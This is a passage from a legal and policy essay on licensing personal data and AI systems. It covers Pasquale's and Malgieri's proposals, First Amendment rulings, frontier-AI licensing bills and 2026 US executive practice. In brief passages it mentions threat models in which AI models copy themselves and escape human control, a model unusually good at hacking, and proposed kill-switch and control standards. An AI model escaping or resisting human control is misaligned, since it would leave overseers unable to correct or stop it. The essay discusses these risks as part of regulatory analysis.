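He has in mind Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, which usually supports free speech claims, sued the company under an Illinois law that requires businesses to get consent before collecting face scans. Clearview argued that it had a First Amendment right to gather and analyze the data. In August 2021 an Illinois trial court found the law content-neutral and held that intermediate scrutiny was "the proper standard".

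This ruling is Pasquale's best authority on the level of scrutiny, but it binds no other court. The court also did not have to consider an official with the power to refuse, because the Illinois law requires companies to ask the person concerned for permission, whereas Pasquale would have them ask the government.

Four Canadian privacy authorities also investigated Clearview. Pasquale writes that they rejected its free expression claim "tout court", or altogether, but the passage he quotes is narrower. The authorities found that Clearview had "neither explained nor demonstrated" how its activities expressed a message of the kind that free expression is meant to protect, and another company might be able to explain this.

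Preventing the chilling of protest is a good reason to pass a law, and a court could well accept it as an important interest. Clearview would still have its own First Amendment claim, since the amendment restrains governments, not companies. A legislature worried mainly about the police could instead forbid them to buy face scans, which would interfere much less with Clearview's work for other customers.

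### Rulings since the essay

Courts have since ruled on several laws milder than a license, with mixed results.

California passed a law in 2022 to protect children online. In 2023 a federal judge blocked it in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, finding, as Atkinson and colleagues note, that its rules on collecting and using children's data infringed the companies' speech rights. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block mainly for the requirement that companies report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and sent most of the rest back to the judge. Like a license application, the report required a company to assess its own risks in writing. The court objected because the assessment called for opinions about content, so an application that asked about encryption and error rates would be safer from a free speech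 challenge.

New Jersey's Daniel's Law applies directly to data brokers. The state enacted it after a lawyer murdered a judge's son at the family's home, and it lets judges, police officers and some others demand that businesses stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. Nearly 20,000 people assigned their claims to the company Atlas, according to *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* by FIRE, a free speech group. FIRE points out that the law covers even addresses that remain available in public records. EPIC (2025), a privacy group on the other side of the dispute, reports that the brokers Atlas sued call the law a content-based restriction that fails strict scrutiny.

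The brokers lost in a federal trial court in 2024 and appealed, and the appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court to interpret the law. In March 2026 the state justices heard argument on whether its notice requirement ensures that only negligent businesses are liable, according to Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform, LLC, et al*. This matters because a court struck down part of West Virginia's version, which had no notice or knowledge requirement, as LexBlog reports. If a drafting detail can defeat even a law meant to prevent murder, a licensing statute as loosely sketched as Pasquale's would be at serious risk of being struck down.

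AI companies have begun to bring similar challenges. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, claiming that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker warns in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional.

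xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, which had published Pasquale's essay, filed a brief in July supporting the law. According to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that make companies disclose accurate information about their products. Even a win for California would help Pasquale only with the disclosure that an application requires. A company that publishes its summary can go on selling its chatbot, whereas an applicant has to wait for permission.

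### Whether AI output is speech

Pasquale wanted to license data "and the AI it powers", so his proposal also depends on whether courts treat AI output as speech. Atkinson and colleagues argue that they should not, because a language model has no intention to communicate and so there is no speaker, and because users have little or no right to receive what it produces. If courts disagreed, requiring a license before a model's release could count as a prior restraint. Atkinson and colleagues also quote two legal scholars who fear that AI companies could then claim "free rein to collect and use personal information" as raw material for protected output.

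Corbin Barthold takes the opposite view in *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. He relies on cases about the rights of readers, such as the Supreme Court's 1965 ruling that Americans may receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office for it. He adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded that a chatbot's words were speech and let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide go ahead. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

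Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to protect a model's output as the user's speech, but think a licensing law could still survive. A safety test for whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons might count as content-based and face strict scrutiny, but the Supreme Court has accepted national security as a compelling interest even where the harm lay in the future. It would be hard to defend a license for ordinary commercial data on that ground, because harms such as an unfair insurance refusal do not threaten national security.

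Barthold concedes that a state can regulate an AI company's "data practices, cybersecurity, energy usage, whatever", as long as it doesn't regulate the model's output. This matters more for Pasquale's proposal than the dispute over chatbots, because it would allow a license limited to how firms secure and correct personal records. Barthold's position would still rule out a license that decided which data a developer may train on, because he counts that choice as editing.

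## From data to AI models: licensing proposals, 2022 to 2026

Within a year of the essay, Pasquale began shifting his licensing proposal from data practices to AI systems. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed "unlawfulness by default" for AI. A developer would assess the risks of its own system and, if they were high, would need approval from a strict regulator, such as a data protection agency, before launch. The regulator would not have to review thousands of harmless applications, but each developer would decide for itself whether it needs a license.

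*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) expanded the idea into a full proposal. It used the definition of high-risk AI in the EU's draft AI Act, which covered AI in products such as cars and medical devices and in eight fields, including hiring, education and policing. It kept the five standards and the burden of proof from the 2021 essay. Its main addition was a document that the developer would have to submit and publish.

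### The justification statement

Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish between explaining a decision and justifying it. A lender might explain that its program refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode. That explanation could be true without establishing whether the lender had any right to use the postcode. A justification needs a norm and proof that the decision meets it.

They take most of their norms from Article 5 of the GDPR, which lists the principles that anyone handling personal data must follow. Suppose a developer wants to sell a program that ranks job applicants. The developer's statement would have to show that the program has a lawful basis, treats applicants fairly and does not exploit their weak position. The program could use only the data it needs, which rules out data on applicants' religion, sexual orientation and likelihood of taking maternity leave. The developer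 would have to prove that the data is correct and current, that the rankings are accurate and that the system is secure. Rejected applicants would also need a workable way to contest the result.

One of these norms, purpose limitation, would require a developer to show that its system relies only on data collected for the declared purpose. A hiring program might pass, but a strict regulator could not license a general-purpose language model, because it learns from text that people wrote for many other reasons. Malgieri and Pasquale use ChatGPT as an example elsewhere in the article but do not say how it could meet this test.

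The developer would publish the justification, or at least a summary, so that people could use it to challenge a decision, complain to a regulator or sue. This goes further than the 2021 essay towards solving the black box problem, because the public would get information as well as the regulator. How much the public learned would depend on what a summary could leave out, and the article sets no rule for trade secrets.

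### How far European law already goes

The GDPR already puts the burden of proving compliance on the company that handles the data, and it requires a written assessment before high-risk processing. In most cases the company can then begin without anyone's permission.

European law used to be stricter. Malgieri and Pasquale point out that under the GDPR's predecessor, Italian law allowed the processing of sensitive data only with written consent and the regulator's prior approval. France required authorization for some uses of genetic and biometric data. These are closer precedents for Pasquale's original proposal than drug approvals or bank rules, because they were licenses for data. But Malgieri and Pasquale do not examine how well they worked. According to the GDPR's preamble, a related duty to notify regulators of data processing was costly and did not always improve protection.

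The draft AI Act required a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system went on sale, to check that the system met the law's rules on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Malgieri and Pasquale call this assessment a "timid" version of what they want. They complain that it leaves out most AI, includes too little on fairness and data protection, and keeps the paperwork confidential.

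They also describe the draft as a form of licensure, which overstates what it required. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, both the draft and the final law let developers carry out the assessment themselves. These developers must meet an ex ante rule, but they don't need a public authority's permission before they start selling.

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses part of the complaint about fairness by requiring public bodies, lenders and some insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

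### Replika, ChatGPT and the small firm

The article's best new argument for acting early is based on two orders in Italy. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered a halt to Replika, an AI companion app, and in March it did the same to ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think both orders were justified. But people had come to depend on the services by then, and Malgieri and Pasquale write that many users were distressed to lose them. If the regulator had examined the apps before anyone grew attached to them, it could have avoided having to choose between the harm of leaving them running and the harm of halting them.

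The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A Vice report they cite for the distress is about users whose AI companions had suddenly begun to reject them sexually. A licensed app could change in the same way. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks, once OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check, so the late intervention did achieve something with modest disruption.

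A bigger difficulty is that the draft AI Act classed chatbots as "limited risk", so a license for high-risk AI on that definition would have covered neither Replika nor ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale object to the classification, and in places they extend their proposal to all AI systems, but they return to high-risk systems in their conclusion. The Italian cases support only the version that covers all AI systems, which would require far more staff.

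Their size threshold also fits the cases badly. They suggest that a developer might have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than 1 million people. By then, a companion app would have many users attached to it, and refusing it permission would cause the harm the license was supposed to prevent. The threshold works better for data, because people do not become dependent on a broker as it collects more files.

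They concede that a company's size is a poor guide to risk. A start-up could sell software that grades students or sorts people by their biometric data, and a few schools or police forces using it could do serious damage. They therefore want lighter duties for small firms instead of exemptions. Yet the article ends by repeating the essay's suggestion that the rules might never apply to smaller companies, and it fills neither of the gaps that the essay left for later work.

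### Licenses for dangerous capabilities

While Malgieri and Pasquale were revising their paper, AI companies took up licensing for a different reason. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Altman was thinking of models that might, for instance, copy themselves and escape human control.

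That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the case in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that it is hard to wait for harm before regulating because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, its developer may be unable to prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread beyond anyone's reach. The last point closely resembles Pasquale's argument that nobody can recall personal data once others have copied it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with one option being to require a license to release a frontier model.

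These proposals would address different harms from Pasquale's. A simple program that wrongly rejects disabled job applicants poses no threat to national security and would pass a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons. A frontier model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers even if it treated every applicant fairly. A regulator could license both kinds of system, but its examiners would need different tests and probably different training.

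Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley tried to combine the two aims in September 2023. Under their bipartisan framework, an independent body would have licensed both sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. By 2025 the senators had turned to testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market.

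Altman changed his mind too, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. More recently, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), though standards don't necessarily require a license.

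### Competition and rigidity

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has objected that licensing AI would be impractical and would shield the dominant companies from competition. His objection carries some weight because he led the agency whose licensing of radio spectrum Malgieri and Pasquale cite as a useful precedent. The precedent is a loose one, because radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, a problem AI models don't have.

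Licensing could weaken competition because a license costs roughly the same for a giant as for a newcomer, and the giant can spread the cost over more customers. A threshold that exempts smaller models would reduce this problem. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places further duties on developers that spend more on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Few start-ups could afford to train such a model. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it, so lawmakers would have to choose between a threshold that misses dangerous models and one that catches small companies. A threshold would help even less with the kind of AI that concerns Pasquale, since he and Malgieri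 admit that a start-up's grading software may need a license.

Far fewer companies build frontier models than trade in personal data, so a licensing authority could examine each model closely. Knowing what to test for is harder. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that the government can't simply fund its own staff to run the necessary tests "because the tests don't exist yet".

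That supports another objection, that licensing is too rigid for a technology that changes this fast. Officials write standards for the models they know, and developers then build something the standards do not fit. A model may also change after approval. Malgieri and Pasquale mention research in which ChatGPT became markedly worse at identifying prime numbers. They propose regular audits and license renewals, much as some authorities recheck the eyesight of older drivers. These checks would catch a licensed system that had deteriorated, but a developer with a safer design that the rules did not anticipate would still need a quick way to get an exception.

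### American practice in 2026

In 2026, the United States came close to licensing frontier models without passing a law. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Some officials then compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 ruled out mandatory licensing of new AI models. Instead, it asked officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers could consult the government on whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give it access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes Section 3(c),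 which says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to the department to ask about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. They feared the controls could set a significant new precedent, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

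Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a general release.

The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), the White House invited companies on August 3 to review it.

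Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the president now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without explicit authority from Congress. He imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats.

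Conner's label is partly right. OpenAI told the government its plans, waited and got approval, which is what an applicant for a license does. But the order did not make it unlawful to release a model without asking. A developer that refused to wait would risk the government using export controls against it, as it had against Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to power without published rules. A statute with clear standards and access to the courts would address much of his objection.

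Pasquale's black box problem concerned secrecy by companies. Under an unpublished framework, the companies and the government may both know rules that the public does not. A developer that has to guess at the rules also can't easily tell whether officials are treating its rivals better.

The table sets the earlier proposals beside this practice.

| | Pasquale's essay, 2021 | Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023 | Frontier proposals, 2023 | US practice, 2026 |
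|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Large-scale collection, analysis, transfer and use of personal data | Putting an AI system on the market | Building or releasing the most capable models | Nothing by general rule; in practice, the release of some frontier models |
| Trigger | Size, such as sensitive data on 1 million people | High-risk use, though some passages cover all AI | Capability or scale; Blumenthal and Hawley add high-risk uses | Government view that a model is a "covered frontier model" |
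| Standard | Security, nondiscrimination, accuracy, appropriateness, correctability | The same five, plus GDPR principles | Safety tests and risk management | Unpublished |
| Burden of proof | Applicant | Developer | Mainly the developer | Unclear |
| Published rules | Assumed, but grounds for refusal missing | Same gap; developer also publishes its justification or a summary | Left to later legislation | Executive order published, framework not |
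| Appeal by a refused firm | Not described | Not described | Left to later legislation | No published procedure |

The last row matters for an American law, since courts expect a licensing scheme that affects speech to offer effective review.

At the end of September the administration returned to voluntary promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A White House task force later gave the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor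 can warn the public or the government, but the pledge alone gives neither the legal power to stop a release.

### The bills in Congress

By December, three serious bills on frontier AI were circulating. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who has to act before a model is released.

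Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these proposals with a full license, because a developer could not release an advanced model until it had approval. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay the release. Schiff announced the bill on December 3 in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The bill would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which goes well beyond anything Pasquale proposed. Most of these rules would take effect only after 18 months, but officials could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, describe it as a floor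 that states could build on, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to evaluate the models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under an earlier draft that the Washington Examiner piece defends, an evaluator that found a model too dangerous would report it, and a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to stop the release. The court would hear the developer before it lost anything. The draft would also put the burden back on the government, an outcome Pasquale had wanted to avoid.

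Other proposals would have the government intervene only in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations. The company could shut down a model on its own servers, but not copies that users have already downloaded.

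None of this shows that Pasquale influenced Congress. The MONITOR Act has the legal form he proposed, but Representative Don Beyer explained the SAFE AI Act by pointing to recent AI incidents and warnings from experts. The three main bills also focus on the most advanced models. Under the MONITOR Act, a data broker would not need a license to sell an insurer a list of people who may have Parkinson's disease, and the insurer would not need one to use it.

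None of the three bills has become law. Eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the original FRONTIER Act was then still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led it with her. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
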